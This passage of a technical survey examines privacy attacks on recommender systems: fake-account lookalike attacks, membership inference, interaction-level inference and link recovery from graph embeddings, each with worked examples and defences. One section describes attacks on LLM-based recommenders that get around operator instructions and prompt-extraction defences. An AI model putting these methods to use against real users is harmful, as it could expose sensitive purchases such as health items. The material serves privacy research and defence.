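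That difference matters because the target may not be the nearest neighbour, even as the only person who owns all eight items. Cosine similarity favours short histories, so this is more likely when the target has bought many items. A target with 200 purchases scores only 0.20, while a customer who has bought five things, three of them among the eight, scores 3/√(8 × 5), or 0.47. The fake accounts then receive that customer's other two purchases, and the attacker cannot tell from the list that they belong to the wrong person.

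The later papers *An Accuracy-Assured Privacy-Preserving Recommender System for Internet Commerce* (2015) and *A Security-assured Accuracy-maximised Privacy Preserving Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithm* (2015) nevertheless assume that the attack succeeds, stating that an attacker learns the target's whole list of ratings through the fake accounts.

### A test on film ratings

The attack did much worse when Frey, Guerraoui and colleagues tried it on MovieLens-100k, a set of 100,000 film ratings by 943 people (*Collaborative Filtering Under a Sybil Attack*, 2015). They used the nearest-neighbour recommender in Mahout, an open-source machine-learning library, with 10 neighbours (k = 10), and created ten fake accounts for each target. The attacker knew between 30% and 90% of the target's ratings, including the stars given. Each fake account requested five recommendations, and a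 guess counted as correct if the target had given the film at least three stars.

Even when the attacker knew half of the target's ratings, fewer than half of the guesses were correct. The average person in the data had rated 106 films, so this attacker typically knew about 53 ratings, far more than eight. When the attacker knew less than half of the ratings, a fake account's ten neighbours were almost never the intended nine fake accounts and the target. When the attacker knew 30%, about a quarter of the fake accounts still had the target among their ten neighbours, mixed with other people.

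Some of the correct guesses may also have been ordinary predictions. The other people in a mixed neighbourhood have tastes similar to the fake accounts, so the target may well have liked the same films they did. Frey and colleagues did not compare the attack with a predictor that had no access to the target's hidden ratings, so their accuracy figures do not show how much of the success came from leakage.

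The attack became less effective when it targeted many people at once. When a quarter of the users were targets, each with ten separate fake accounts, the share of fake accounts that had their target as a neighbour fell sharply. When half were targets, it fell to a few percent, even for the targets who were easiest to isolate. By then there were about five times as many fake accounts as real people, and fake accounts that imitated people with similar tastes were displacing each other's targets as neighbours.

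### The choice of similarity measure

Frey's team attributed the poor results to the similarity between real users. All but 45 of the 943 users had at least one "perfectly similar" counterpart, meaning another user whose similarity to them was 1. When a target had two or more, no fake account obtained the intended neighbourhood, however much the attacker knew.

These counterparts may have had different tastes. Mahout's version of cosine similarity ignores films that only one of the two people has rated. If two people have only one film in common, and one gave it five stars while the other gave it one, their similarity is (5 × 1)/(5 × 1), which is 1. A stranger can therefore tie with the target because of a single film. The paper does not report how many of the counterparts had so little in common.

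The shop example shows how much depends on the formula. Here are the scores that four accounts would have with one of the attacker's fake accounts:

| Account | Number of shared items | Ordinary cosine | Cosine over shared items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another fake account | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Target, with 50 purchases | 8 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Customer with 50 purchases, 3 shared | 3 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
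| Customer with 5 purchases, 3 shared | 3 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

If a shop counted shared items, the attacker would get the intended neighbourhood. Ordinary cosine would rank the customer with five purchases ahead of the target. Cosine over shared items would give all four the same score, which protects the target but would also make it useless for finding good neighbours from purchases. Star ratings give this measure more information, but it still treats a stranger with one film in common as an ideal match.

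Frey and colleagues acknowledged that a similarity measure that also counted unshared films might change their results. Members of the team later compared several measures on real datasets in *Collaborative Filtering Under a Sybil Attack: Similarity Metrics do Matter!* (Boutet, De Moor, Frey and colleagues, 2018), and found that existing measures behaved very differently under the attack. They also designed a measure that kept recommendations good while making the attacker's guesses less accurate, with the best balance of those they tested. The weak results on MovieLens therefore reveal little about the risk on a site that uses a different measure.

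### What gets in the attacker's way

A few mistakes in what the attacker knows do little to weaken the attack. If the target never bought two of the eight items, their score with the fake accounts falls from 0.40 to 0.30, still twice the stranger's 0.15. Missing details can matter more. In early tests, Frey's team found that the attack was less effective when the attacker knew which films the target had rated but not the ratings.

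The basic method works less well on some recommenders because of how they choose neighbours. *ReuseKNN* (Müllner, Lex and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that predicts a person's rating of a film from the k most similar people who have rated that film. Fake accounts that have not rated it therefore cannot be among those k neighbours. If k is 3 and the target has rated the film, the target's rating would be averaged with those of two strangers.

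Müllner and colleagues also propose relying on the same few neighbours repeatedly, so that the system seldom uses most people's data. The system adds random noise to the ratings of anyone whose data it uses more often than a set limit. On five datasets, this reduced the number of people who needed noise and gave more accurate recommendations than adding noise for everyone. But they measured risk mainly by how often the system used a person's data, and an attacker who wants one sensitive item may need only a few recommendations. A target whose data the system had rarely used could still be below the limit, and so have no noise added, when that item appeared.

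A shop could instead require at least two neighbours to own an item before recommending it. In the example, this would hide all 42 of the target's other purchases, because the target is the only neighbour who has them. However, the attacker could still test a guess. If they buy a glucose meter with one fake account, the other two will each have one neighbour who owns a meter, so the shop will recommend it to them only if the target owns one too. A higher minimum requires more of these planted purchases, but the attacker can still test guesses as long as the minimum is no greater than k. The rule would also remove unusual recommendations for honest customers.

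Cost is another obstacle on sites where the attacker must buy items. Three accounts with 8 items each require 24 purchases, and a shop that used ten neighbours would require 80. Calandrino and colleagues decided against creating artificial purchase histories on Amazon for their experiments because it would have been too expensive. The attack is more practical on sites that rely on free ratings or clicks. Frey's team suggest that a paying attacker could copy fewer items, though this would make the target harder to isolate.

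The fake accounts are also conspicuous, since few real customers have identical histories. An attacker could disguise them by giving each one four unrelated items and ignoring those items when they appear in the recommendations. The target's score would fall only to 8/√(12 × 50), or 0.33. A sudden drop in the quality of the target's own recommendations would be harder to hide. This could happen if the fake accounts also become the target's nearest neighbours, because they own little that the target lacks or would want.

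### Fake accounts that promote a product

Most evidence on detecting fake accounts comes from a different attack, often called shilling or poisoning, which uses them to push a product into other people's recommendations. In one test by Fang and colleagues, fake accounts equal to 1% of the real users made an unpopular item appear on about 580 times as many top-ten lists. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) is an attempt to make such attacks work across different recommenders. Someone promoting a product has to change what many real users see, whereas someone spying on one person only has to read the recommendations their own fake accounts receive.

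Fang's team trained a classifier to recognise promotional accounts from their ratings. It missed between 20% and 50% of them, and the promotion still worked after the site removed the detected accounts. The same detection rate would disrupt a lookalike attack more. If a site that uses ten neighbours removed five of the ten fake accounts, each remaining fake would have four fake neighbours, the target and five strangers. The attacker could open replacements, but would again need to get the number right. However, a detector trained on promotional accounts might miss more lookalike accounts, because their rating patterns are different.

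### Recommenders built on embeddings

On a site that uses learned embeddings, a fake account's recommendations mostly reflect what owners of its 8 items tend to like, rather than any single neighbour's purchases. This is because the account's embedding is fitted to those items, and each product's embedding depends on everyone who bought it. Deleting the target's glucose meter from the data and retraining the model would usually change the recommendations very little, so a correct guess that the target owns one would usually be a prediction from other customers' purchases.

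The fake accounts may even work against the attacker. Each one adds another customer who owns the 8 items but no meter, so training may lower the meter's score for anyone with those items. The attack has a better chance with a very rare product. If the target is one of only two buyers, the product's embedding depends heavily on the target's history, and the product might get an unusually high score for a lookalike account. No one appears to have published a test of this with lookalike accounts.

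There is evidence that fake accounts can extract information from these systems without imitating the target. Hidano and colleagues injected accounts into recommenders based on matrix factorisation, which learn embeddings from the user-item matrix. The accounts gave ratings designed to link chosen "decoy" items to the private behaviour the attacker wanted to uncover.

Embeddings also protect users less if a system uses them only to find similar users and then draws on those users' ratings directly. Müllner's team showed that their method of reusing neighbours could be extended to embeddings from neural recommenders. In such a system, a fake account whose embedding was close enough to the target's could again receive recommendations based on the target's ratings.

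Some recommenders built on large language models also place individual users' histories in the prompt as examples. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, He, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could tell that a particular person's history was among those examples, and concluded that the threat was realistic.

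## Testing whether a user or an interaction was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out from a recommender's output which records the company used to train it. Unlike the attacks in the last two sections, this needs neither fake accounts nor months of monitoring. The attacker usually works from some of one person's past items and that person's top-K list, without scores.

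### Comparing a history with a list

A shop's suggestions to Ana should resemble her past purchases more closely if its recommender was trained on them. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) used this idea to develop the first membership attack on recommenders in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*.

The attacker starts with a collection of ratings that covers the shop's items, perhaps gathered from public web pages, and uses it to learn an embedding for every item. These are the attacker's own embeddings, since the shop keeps its own secret. The attacker then averages the embeddings of the items Ana bought, averages those of the items the shop recommends to her, and subtracts:

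z = (average of past items) − (average of recommended items)

Suppose Ana's purchases average (0.6, 0.2) and her recommendations average (0.5, 0.3). Then z is (0.1, −0.1), which is small. If the shop had shown her general bestsellers averaging (0.2, 0.6), z would be (0.4, −0.4).

The attacker trains a shadow model, a recommender that imitates the shop's, to learn which differences are typical of members. The attacker knows whose data went into the shadow model, so they can compute z for its members and non-members and train a small neural network to tell the two groups apart. They then give that network the z computed from Ana's real recommendations.

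Zhang's team tested the attack on music purchases from Amazon, listening data from Last.fm and film ratings from MovieLens. They used lists of 100 items and dropped users with fewer than 20 interactions. The target was an item-to-item system, a latent factor model (which learns embeddings) or neural collaborative filtering, which replaces the dot product with a neural network. The table gives the attack's AUC when the shadow model used the same algorithm as the target and similar data. AUC is the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

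| Target recommender | Amazon music | Last.fm | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-to-item | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.998 |
| Latent factor model | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.987 | 0.916 | 0.998 |

These figures are very high, but they depend on long recommendation lists. When the attacker saw 20 recommendations instead of 100, the AUC in one MovieLens test fell from 0.998 to 0.764. The figures also depend on how well the shadow model imitates the target. On the Amazon data, a shadow model built with neural collaborative filtering did about as well as chance against the other two kinds of recommender, with AUCs of 0.513 and 0.494. Other mismatches between the shadow and target algorithms varied widely in their effect. On the same data, a latent factor shadow model cut the AUC against neural collaborative filtering from 0.987 to 0.554, while an item-to-item one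 raised the AUC against the latent factor model from 0.775 to 0.885. An attacker who doesn't know the target's algorithm can't tell in advance how well a shadow model will work.

Zhang's team also proposed a defence called popularity randomization. In their experiments, members received personal recommendations and every non-member received the same 100 most popular items, which made non-members easy to spot. The defence instead gives each non-member a random selection from a larger pool, here 100 of the 1,000 most popular items. On the Amazon data, the attack's AUC against neural collaborative filtering fell from 0.987 to 0.576. Against the latent factor model, it fell to between 0.500 and 0.513 on all three datasets. The item-to-item system remained vulnerable, with an AUC of 0.812 on the Amazon data.

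The reported loss in recommendation performance was small, for example 2% with the item-to-item system on MovieLens. This defence doesn't change members' lists, so the whole loss falls on newcomers, who get a random selection from the top 1,000 items when the system has nothing else to recommend to them. If the 2% is an average over all users, newcomers' own loss is larger.

### When the shadow model is a poor imitation

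An outsider rarely knows which algorithm a shop uses or has data that resemble its customers'. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Learning for Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, tried to make the attack work without either. They identified two sources of error: the classifier learns from a shadow model whose differences z may be very unlike the target's, and each z is only an estimate because the attacker's item embeddings are not the shop's.

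To handle the mismatch, the attacker trains an encoder that splits each z into a part common to both recommenders and a part specific to one of them. The encoder learns from the target's users as well as the shadow model's, although the attacker doesn't know which of the target's users are members. To handle the estimation error, the attacker weights each z by how accurate it seems, alternating between updating the weights and retraining the encoder and classifier.

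In one test, the attacker built a latent factor model on film ratings and used it to attack an item-to-item system trained on music purchases. Wang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.980, compared with 0.608 for the original attack. The AUC exceeded 0.8 in more than 80% of their combinations of algorithm and dataset. Most of the gain seems to come from the weights. In one of the harder settings, the original attack had an AUC of 0.525, which rose only to 0.553 with the encoder added and to 0.999 with the weights added.

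A high AUC means only that the attack tends to score members above non-members. To decide whether a particular person was in the training data, the attacker also needs a cut-off score, and one that suits the shadow model may be badly wrong for the target model. This may explain why the debiased attack did much worse in later tests by another team. Against neural collaborative filtering on MovieLens, it labelled every user a member.

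### Doing without a shadow model

That other team proposed a much simpler attack. Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks*, open a new account, buy nothing with it, and record what the shop recommends. Since the shop knows nothing about this customer, the list should consist of bestsellers. The attacker then measures two distances with averaged item embeddings, as before:

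- α<sub>1</sub>, from the target's recommendations to the bestsellers
- α<sub>2</sub>, from the target's recommendations to the target's own past items

If α<sub>1</sub> is larger, the list resembles the person's history more than it resembles the bestsellers, and the attacker concludes that the person is a member. This comparison gives a separate cut-off for each person, so the attacker doesn't have to choose one. The attacker also doesn't need to know the shop's algorithm or have data similar to its customers' data, and needs only some source of ratings from which to learn item embeddings.

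The team tested the attack on five recommenders and three datasets. On MovieLens, it identified between 61% and 99.9% of members and wrongly flagged between 2.5% and 5.9% of non-members. It identified between 24% and 85% of members on Amazon beauty products and between 21% and 98% on Ta-feng, a grocery purchase dataset. It produced no false positives on either of these two datasets. The attack took about 4 seconds on average, compared with roughly two minutes for the original attack and more than two and a half hours for the debiased one.

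The absence of false positives follows almost directly from the set-up. If a non-member receives the same list as the empty account, α<sub>1</sub> is zero. No distance can be smaller than zero, so the rule can never flag that person. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the shop showing bestsellers to newcomers.

Many shops don't. A hybrid recommender uses personal attributes such as age and occupation alongside purchases, so it can personalise even a newcomer's list. *Reference Recommendation* is the name Chi, Zhang and others gave to an attack that replaces the empty account with a second query about the same person. As *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems* describes it, the attacker first asks for recommendations based on the target's history and attributes, then asks again with the attributes alone.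 The second list is the reference. The attacker computes

ρ = (distance from the list to the history) / (distance from the list to the reference)

and declares the person a member if ρ is below 1. Suppose Ana's recommendations lie 0.3 from her purchases and 0.6 from the list that the shop would give any woman of her age and occupation. Then ρ is 0.5, and the attacker says that she is a member.

On two hybrid systems and two sizes of MovieLens, this rule was right between 75% and 93% of the time, while both shadow-model attacks were right about half the time. With its cut-off set to give a 1% false-positive rate, the rule caught between 56% and 99.8% of members. Against a system called Heater on the larger dataset, the fixed cut-off of 1 was right only 84% of the time. A cut-off giving a 1% false-positive rate would catch 97.8% of members there, and would be right about 98% of the time if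 half the users were members. An attacker could do better by adjusting the cut-off, but would need some people whose membership they already knew.

The researchers also added random noise to members' histories, using smaller values of the differential-privacy parameter ε to add more noise. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, the attack's accuracy against the DropoutNet system fell from 91% to 80% at ε = 1 and to 51% at ε = 0.1.

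This attack assumes that a user's history affects the recommended list mainly when the system was trained on that history. A system that accepts any history at query time and recommends similar items may do the same for a user who was not in the training data. If so, a low ρ would show only that the system can use a history, and could not be used to infer whose data it was trained on.

### What a user-level attack has found out

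All of these attacks require the person's history, which is usually the sensitive part. An attacker who knows that Ana bought a glucose meter gains little from learning that the shop trained on her purchases. Zhang and colleagues argue that membership itself can be sensitive if everyone in the training data shares a health condition. Membership would be sensitive for a specialist clinic's recommender, but an attacker who has Ana's history from that clinic already knows she was a patient. The attacker learns something new only if the history came from somewhere else, for example if a treatment recommender had trained on records pooled from several hospitals.

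The attacker also needs Ana's recommendations, and someone who can log in as Ana to see them can normally read her order history too. Copying her purchases into a fake account doesn't help, because that account's recommendations would reflect the copied purchases whether or not the shop had trained on Ana's. The attack therefore suits someone who can submit any history to the recommender and see the resulting recommendations, such as a developer using it as a service.

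A more convincing use is an audit, which Zhang's team also suggest. Ana has her own history and her own recommendation list, and she may want to check whether a shop honoured her request to leave her out of training. But false positives matter a great deal in an audit, and the experiments are of little help in estimating them. An item-to-item system can learn similarities from other people's purchases and then look up the items closest to Ana's. Her list would then resemble her history even if the shop had left her out, and the attack would wrongly identify her data as part of the training set.

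In the tests by Zhang's, Wang's and Chi's teams, this could not happen, because non-members had histories but received bestsellers. An attack can then succeed just by recognising a personalised list, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this was easy. They ran K-means, which groups points without labelled examples, on the differences z, and it reached an AUC of 0.805 against the item-to-item system on MovieLens without a shadow model. Popularity randomization provides stronger evidence. It leaves members' data and lists unchanged and varies only what non-members are shown, yet it reduced the attack on the latent factor model to guessing, so z was too crude to detect any trace of training the members' lists carried.

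In a fairer experiment, all users would have a history and receive personalised recommendations, and they would differ only in whether the model had trained on their history. He and colleagues' survey of these attacks recommends that evaluations account for similarity between users, the distribution of interactions and the shop's recommendation policy. The hybrid tests come closest to this experiment because one algorithm serves everybody. In those tests, the original attack was right between 49% and 55% of the time. Some signal remained, since the attack still identified between 3% and 25% of members when the cut-off was set to keep false positives at 1%.

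### Inferring a single interaction

An attacker who doesn't already know that Ana bought a glucose meter can try to find out whether that purchase is in the training data. This is harder than finding out whether Ana's data were used at all, because the meter is one of many purchases that shaped her recommendation list. *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack against Recommender Systems with Long-tailed Distribution* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MINER, an attack that tries to do this using only a top-K list.

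MINER compares the item in question with every item on the person's list. For a candidate i and a recommended item j in position r, it computes

(distance between i and j) / log<sub>2</sub>(r + 1)

The divisor is 1 for the top item, 2 for the third and 3 for the seventh. If the meter's embedding lies 0.2 from Ana's top recommendation and 0.6 from her third, the two values are 0.2 and 0.3. The division shrinks values further down the list, so the top positions count for more. MINER repeats the calculation with four definitions of distance, which gives 400 numbers for a list of 100 items, and a classifier trained on a shadow model uses them to predict membership. If the attacker knows which items the shop recommended but not their order, MINER treats them all as ranked first.

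Rare items are a problem because a shadow model has few purchases from which to learn their embeddings. Zhong's team follow convention in calling the most popular 20% of items the head and the rest the tail. Tail items are often the sensitive ones. The team give the example of a health recommender, where a treatment for HIV reveals more about a user than a treatment for flu.

MINER deals with rarity in two ways. It trains the shadow model on a knowledge graph, a public database of facts about items, so that an obscure book can borrow information from others by the same author. It also trains two classifiers side by side. One sees interactions in their natural proportions, which are mostly with popular items, and the other sees a sample balanced between head and tail. At the start of training, only the first counts. Its weight after t of T rounds is

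α = 1 − (t / γT)²

With γ set to 2, as in the main tests, α falls from 1 to 0.75, which gradually shifts the emphasis to rare items. When the attack runs, it gives both classifiers equal weight.

The results below are for attacks on CKE, a recommender that itself uses a knowledge graph, with Amazon book data. The baselines are the attack by Zhang's team, adapted to single interactions, and an earlier attack with white-box access to the recommender's item embeddings. A federated server might also have that access.

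| Attack | Accuracy, popular items | Accuracy, rare items | Members caught at 5% false positives (all items) | Same, rare items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINER | 85% | 78% | 15% | 14% |
| Adapted user-level attack | 86% | 54% | 10% | 1% |
| White-box attack | 64% | 57% | 7% | 5% |

MINER beat the white-box attack on both popular and rare items, but its advantage over the adapted user-level attack came entirely from the rare ones. Its accuracy on rare items fell to 54% without the classifier trained on the balanced sample, but only to 74% without the rank discount. MINER also worked when the shadow and target data differed. Its overall accuracy was 81% when the shadow data came from Last.fm and the target used books, and 77% for the worst combination of datasets.

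The results at low false-positive rates are much weaker. MINER was right 82% of the time overall, but an attacker limited to wrongly flagging 5% of non-members would catch just 15% of members. This is surprisingly low. If MINER's errors fell equally on both groups, it flagged about 82% of members and 18% of non-members. Keeping a random 28% of those flags would also give a 5% false-positive rate, but would catch 23% of members. MINER's scores may therefore be poor at separating its correct flags from its wrong ones.

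The choice of non-members also makes the results hard to interpret. The members were recorded interactions, and the non-members were random pairs of a user and an item with no interaction between them. A book the user has read is more likely than a random book to resemble their recommendations, so a classifier can learn to separate the two groups by recognising the user's taste. MINER might flag Ana's cookbook only because her other purchases had filled her list with cooking equipment, in which case it would have inferred the purchase from her taste without detecting that it was in the training data. A test of membership alone would need non-members that were real purchases left out of the training data.

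### Noise against MINER

Zhong and colleagues tested several defences, two of which add noise. One adds it to the finished item embeddings. The other, DP-SGD, adds it to each training update and comes with a differential-privacy guarantee. They compared both with their own defence, RGL, which trains an imitation of the attack alongside the recommender and penalises the recommender whenever the imitation scores members and non-members differently.

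They measured protection by the relative fall in MINER's accuracy. A fall of 40% takes it from 82% to about 49%, which is guessing. On the book data, achieving that cost the following share of the recommender's hit ratio, meaning the proportion of held-out items that appear in users' lists:

| Defence | Loss of hit ratio |
|---|---|
| RGL | 14% |
| Noise in the item embeddings | 58% |
| DP-SGD | 92% |

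A recommender that loses 92% of its hits is of little use. But the comparison favours RGL, because RGL trains against an attack much like the one in the test, whereas differential privacy limits every membership attack, including ones not yet invented. RGL still worked when it trained against a cruder attack than MINER. With a simple linear model that used only some of MINER's features, RGL reduced MINER's accuracy by 29% and the hit ratio by 11%.

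### RecLiRA and the privacy score

A shop that wants to know how much a record could reveal can run a stronger test than an outsider who sees only recommendation lists. *RecPS* (He, Gu and Chen, 2025) introduces one such test, RecLiRA, which uses the probability the model assigns to each interaction. It adapts LiRA (likelihood-ratio attack), a method for testing whether a classifier was trained on a particular example.

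In its full form, LiRA asks how much more likely the model's output would be if it had trained on the record than if it had not:

Λ = P(output | record was in training) / P(output | record was not in training)

To estimate both probabilities, the tester trains many shadow models, some with the record and some without. RecLiRA uses a version that needs less computation. It estimates only the denominator of the ratio and tests whether the output is unusually high for a record the model was not trained on.

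He et al. train about 500 shadow models, each on a random half of the interactions, so any given purchase is missing from about 250 of them. If a model gives the purchase a probability p, they compute q = |2p − 1|, which measures how far p is from 0.5, and then φ = log(q / (1 − q)), which gives the values a roughly normal distribution. They fit a normal distribution to the φ values of at least 30 records left out of training. If p is 0.95, then q is 0.9 and φ is 2.2. If unseen records average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, about 98.6% of them would score lower, so the model probably trained on this one. A probability of 0.05 gives the same q as 0.95, so a confident rejection also counts as evidence of membership.

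RecLiRA achieved AUCs above 0.9 against neural collaborative filtering and LightGCN on all three datasets, and around 0.99 on Amazon music and beauty products. It also did far better than a modified version of MINER at low false-positive rates, but the comparison is unequal because RecLiRA uses probabilities, while MINER was designed for an attacker who sees only a list. RecLiRA doesn't apply to models such as matrix factorisation whose scores are not probabilities. However, its procedure for choosing non-members is better because it uses real interactions that a shadow model happened not to train on, so an attack can't succeed just by recognising a person's taste.

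He and colleagues use the attack to give each interaction a privacy score:

score = ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

They try many cut-offs for each interaction and keep the one that gives the highest ratio. A user's score is the average over their interactions. The strictest form of differential privacy, with parameter ε, would cap the score at ε. The models in the experiments had no such protection, and users' scores ranged from 4.06 to 4.97, meaning the true-positive rate was between 58 and 144 times the false-positive rate.

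The precision of these numbers is doubtful. With about 250 models trained without a given purchase, the smallest false-positive rate above zero is 1 in 250, so no interaction can score much more than 5.5, however exposed it is. Near that limit, the score depends on one or two false positives. Choosing the best of many cut-offs on the same models also tends to inflate the score.

The scores are meant to help people decide what to delete. On the Amazon music data, removing all interactions of the 5% of users with the highest scores reduced the hit ratio by 37% for neural collaborative filtering and by 11% for LightGCN. Removing only the most exposed 70% of those users' interactions reduced it by 16% and 10%, respectively, and brought all of those users below the original cutoff for the top 5%. Part of the drop in their scores is arithmetic, because removing a user's highest-scoring interactions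 leaves a lower average. Removing the top users also made between 10% and 20% of the remaining users slightly more exposed.

### How many flags are right

Most of these experiments use roughly equal numbers of members and non-members. A real attacker who wants to discover what people bought has to search through far more pairs that never happened. Suppose they test 20,000 pairs of a user and an item, of which 100 are real interactions, with an attack that has a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1%:

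| | Pairs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real interactions | 100 | 10 |
| No interaction | 19,900 | 199 |

Only 10 of the 209 flags are correct, a precision of about 5%. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, 10 out of every 11 flags from the same attack would be correct.

The general rule is easiest to see in odds:

odds that a flag is right = odds beforehand × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

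Before the attack, the odds that an interaction is real are 100 to 19,900, or 1 to 199. The attack multiplies these odds by 10, which gives 10 to 199. MINER's 15% true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate multiplies them by only 3, so 15 of its 1,010 flags would be real interactions. An attack would need a true-positive rate 199 times its false-positive rate for a flag to be as likely right as wrong, which corresponds to a privacy score of 5.3. Even the highest user score in the experiments by He's team, 4.97, would give a precision of only 42%.

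An attacker who already suspects something can draw a much stronger conclusion from a flag. If Ana's insurer thinks there is a 20% chance that she bought a glucose meter, the prior odds are 1 to 4. A flag from the attack with a 10% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate would change the odds to 10 to 4, raising the insurer's estimate to 71%. The absence of a flag would reveal almost nothing, because the attack would flag her only 10% of the time even if she had bought one.

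For whole users, by contrast, members outnumber non-members. If a shop trains on 95% of its customers, guessing "member" for every customer is right 95% of the time without an attack. The more informative answer is then "non-member", which is what a customer checking an opt-out hopes to find, but the researchers designed and tuned their attacks to identify members reliably.

### Histories in a language model's prompt

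A shop can use a language model to recommend items without training it on purchases. The shop gives the model a prompt containing customers' histories, each followed by the items recommended to that customer, and asks it to do the same for someone new. In this setting, a person is a member if their history is in the prompt. The model processes that history directly each time it answers, so a membership test doesn't depend on one record leaving a trace among millions of others during training.

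An attacker could ask the model whether it was given data about a user who watched certain films, but the operator can easily instruct the model to refuse such questions. He et al. therefore designed two attacks that look like ordinary requests for recommendations.

ItemMem relies on the model's tendency to repeat recommendations from its prompt. The attacker knows the target's history and the recommendations that would accompany it in the prompt. They submit the history, ask for ten recommendations, and count how many match the ones they know. If the number exceeds a threshold, they conclude that the target's example is in the prompt.

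RecInertia tests whether a target's history is in the model's prompt by checking how much the recommendations change when that history is altered. The attacker requests recommendations based on the target's real history, then replaces some of the items with very different ones and requests recommendations again. If the prompt contains the original example, the second list tends to stay close to the first. Otherwise, it reflects the altered history. The attacker compares the two lists using embeddings of their text. Replacing more items doesn't always make the test more accurate, perhaps because the model then gives more weight to the new history than to the example.

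The team tested both attacks on six open models, from a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma to OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, with examples from one to ten customers in the prompt. They found that both attacks worked, but the older approach of comparing a customer's history with the recommended items did not. That failure fits how these systems work, since a language model tailors its suggestions to whatever history is in the request, whether or not the prompt also contains that history as an example.

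The attacker again has to know the person's history, and now their recommendations as well. The base rate could also be very low. If a shop with a million customers puts ten random histories in every prompt, the chance that Ana's is one of them is 1 in 100,000. But some systems choose examples that resemble the customer making the request, so an attacker who submits Ana's history may cause such a system to retrieve her record. A positive result would then be much more likely to be right, but it would show only that the shop's database contains her record.

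He and colleagues tried two defences borrowed from work on preventing prompt extraction. One adds instructions not to reveal which users the model has seen and to vary its recommendations. The other has a second model check each answer and request a new one if it looks too much like an example. Both weakened the attacks in a few cases, but the attacks remained effective overall. Checking answers one at a time is a poor match for RecInertia in particular, because that attack relies on the similarity between two lists, each of which may look harmless.

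## Recovering links from graph neural network recommenders

A recommender built on a graph neural network learns from recorded user-item interactions during training, as other embedding systems do. It then uses those interactions again, as links in a graph, to calculate each customer's embedding by combining the vectors of the items they bought. Each purchase therefore changes the buyer's embedding according to a known formula, so an attacker may be able to work backwards from the model's output to the purchase.

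### How a purchase enters an embedding

*LightGCN* (He, Li and colleagues, 2020) greatly simplified this formula. It removed two operations that an earlier graph recommender, NGCF, uses to transform the vectors between layers. On data from Gowalla, a location check-in app, this raised recall (the share of held-out items that appear in the recommendations) from 0.155 to 0.174.

What remains is a weighted sum. If n(u) is the number of items that user u has and n(i) is the number of users who have item i, the user's vector at layer k+1 is

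e<sub>u</sub><sup>(k+1)</sup> = Σ e<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup> / √(n(u) × n(i))

where the sum covers every item i that u has interacted with. Item vectors follow the same rule in the other direction, adding up the vectors of the item's users.

Suppose Ana has bought a cookbook that three other customers also own and a glucose meter that nobody else owns, but she has not bought a tent. To keep the items' contributions separate, we can give the cookbook the starting vector (1, 0, 0), the meter (0, 1, 0), and the tent (0, 0, 1).

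| Ana's purchase | Buyers | Weight | Contribution to Ana's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookbook | 4 | 1/√(2 × 4) = 0.354 | (0.354, 0, 0) |
| Glucose meter | 1 | 1/√(2 × 1) = 0.707 | (0, 0.707, 0) |

Ana's vector after one layer is the sum, (0.354, 0.707, 0), and anyone who knows the starting vectors can read her purchases from it. The meter has twice the cookbook's weight because it has a quarter as many buyers. If we delete the meter, the vector becomes (0.5, 0, 0). The cookbook's weight rises because it is now Ana's only purchase.

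The difference is larger in a busy shop. For a customer with 100 purchases, a bestseller with 10,000 buyers has a weight of 0.001, and an item with five buyers has a weight of 0.045. Rare purchases therefore leave the clearest trace, as they did in the related-items lists. A rarely bought item's own vector also exposes its buyers. After one layer, the meter's vector is 0.707 times Ana's starting vector, while the cookbook's is a mixture of four people's starting vectors.

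### Why real embeddings are harder to read

A real shop has far more items than an embedding has numbers, so each item cannot have its own position in the embedding. Training sets the starting vectors and tends to make them similar for items that the same people buy. If two brands of glucose meter have almost the same starting vector, Ana's embedding will barely show which one she owns. LightGCN also averages all the layers for the final embedding, which mixes Ana's own starting vector with those of her items.

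Someone who stole both the starting vectors and the final embeddings, neither of which an ordinary customer sees, could undo part of this mixing. In a one-layer model, doubling Ana's final embedding and subtracting her starting vector leaves exactly the weighted sum of her items' starting vectors. If she has bought two of a shop's 40,000 items, there are about 800 million possible pairs, and a computer could check them all. With 50 purchases, the attacker could not check every combination and would have to look for items that account for most of the sum.

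Scores are a less direct source, and they show how recommending new items makes recorded links harder to recognise. Suppose that each customer and each item has a starting vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. Each of the cookbook's four owners has bought two things, and one of them, Ben, is the only person to have bought the tent. These are Ana's scores:

| Item | Bought by Ana? | Score with one layer | Score with two layers |
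|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose meter | Yes | 0.354 | 0.255 |
| Cookbook | Yes | 0.177 | 0.157 |
| Tent | No | 0 | 0.020 |

With one layer, each score is half the weight of the link, so every score above zero reveals a purchase. But this model would be useless as a recommender, because everything Ana has not bought would tie at zero. A second layer adds the path from Ana to the cookbook to Ben to his tent, which gives the tent a positive score although Ana has no link to it.

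Learned starting vectors make the difference even less clear. Training might give the tent a vector close to Ana's because people with similar histories buy tents, and the tent could then score higher than something she owns. A good recommender should produce such scores, so an attacker cannot treat every high score as evidence of a purchase.

A link can also affect an embedding without being in the training data, because training adjusts only LightGCN's starting vectors. A shop could add new purchases to the graph and recalculate the embeddings without retraining. An attacker who recovered one of those purchases would have inferred a link, but not membership in the training data.

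### Link stealing from graph classifiers

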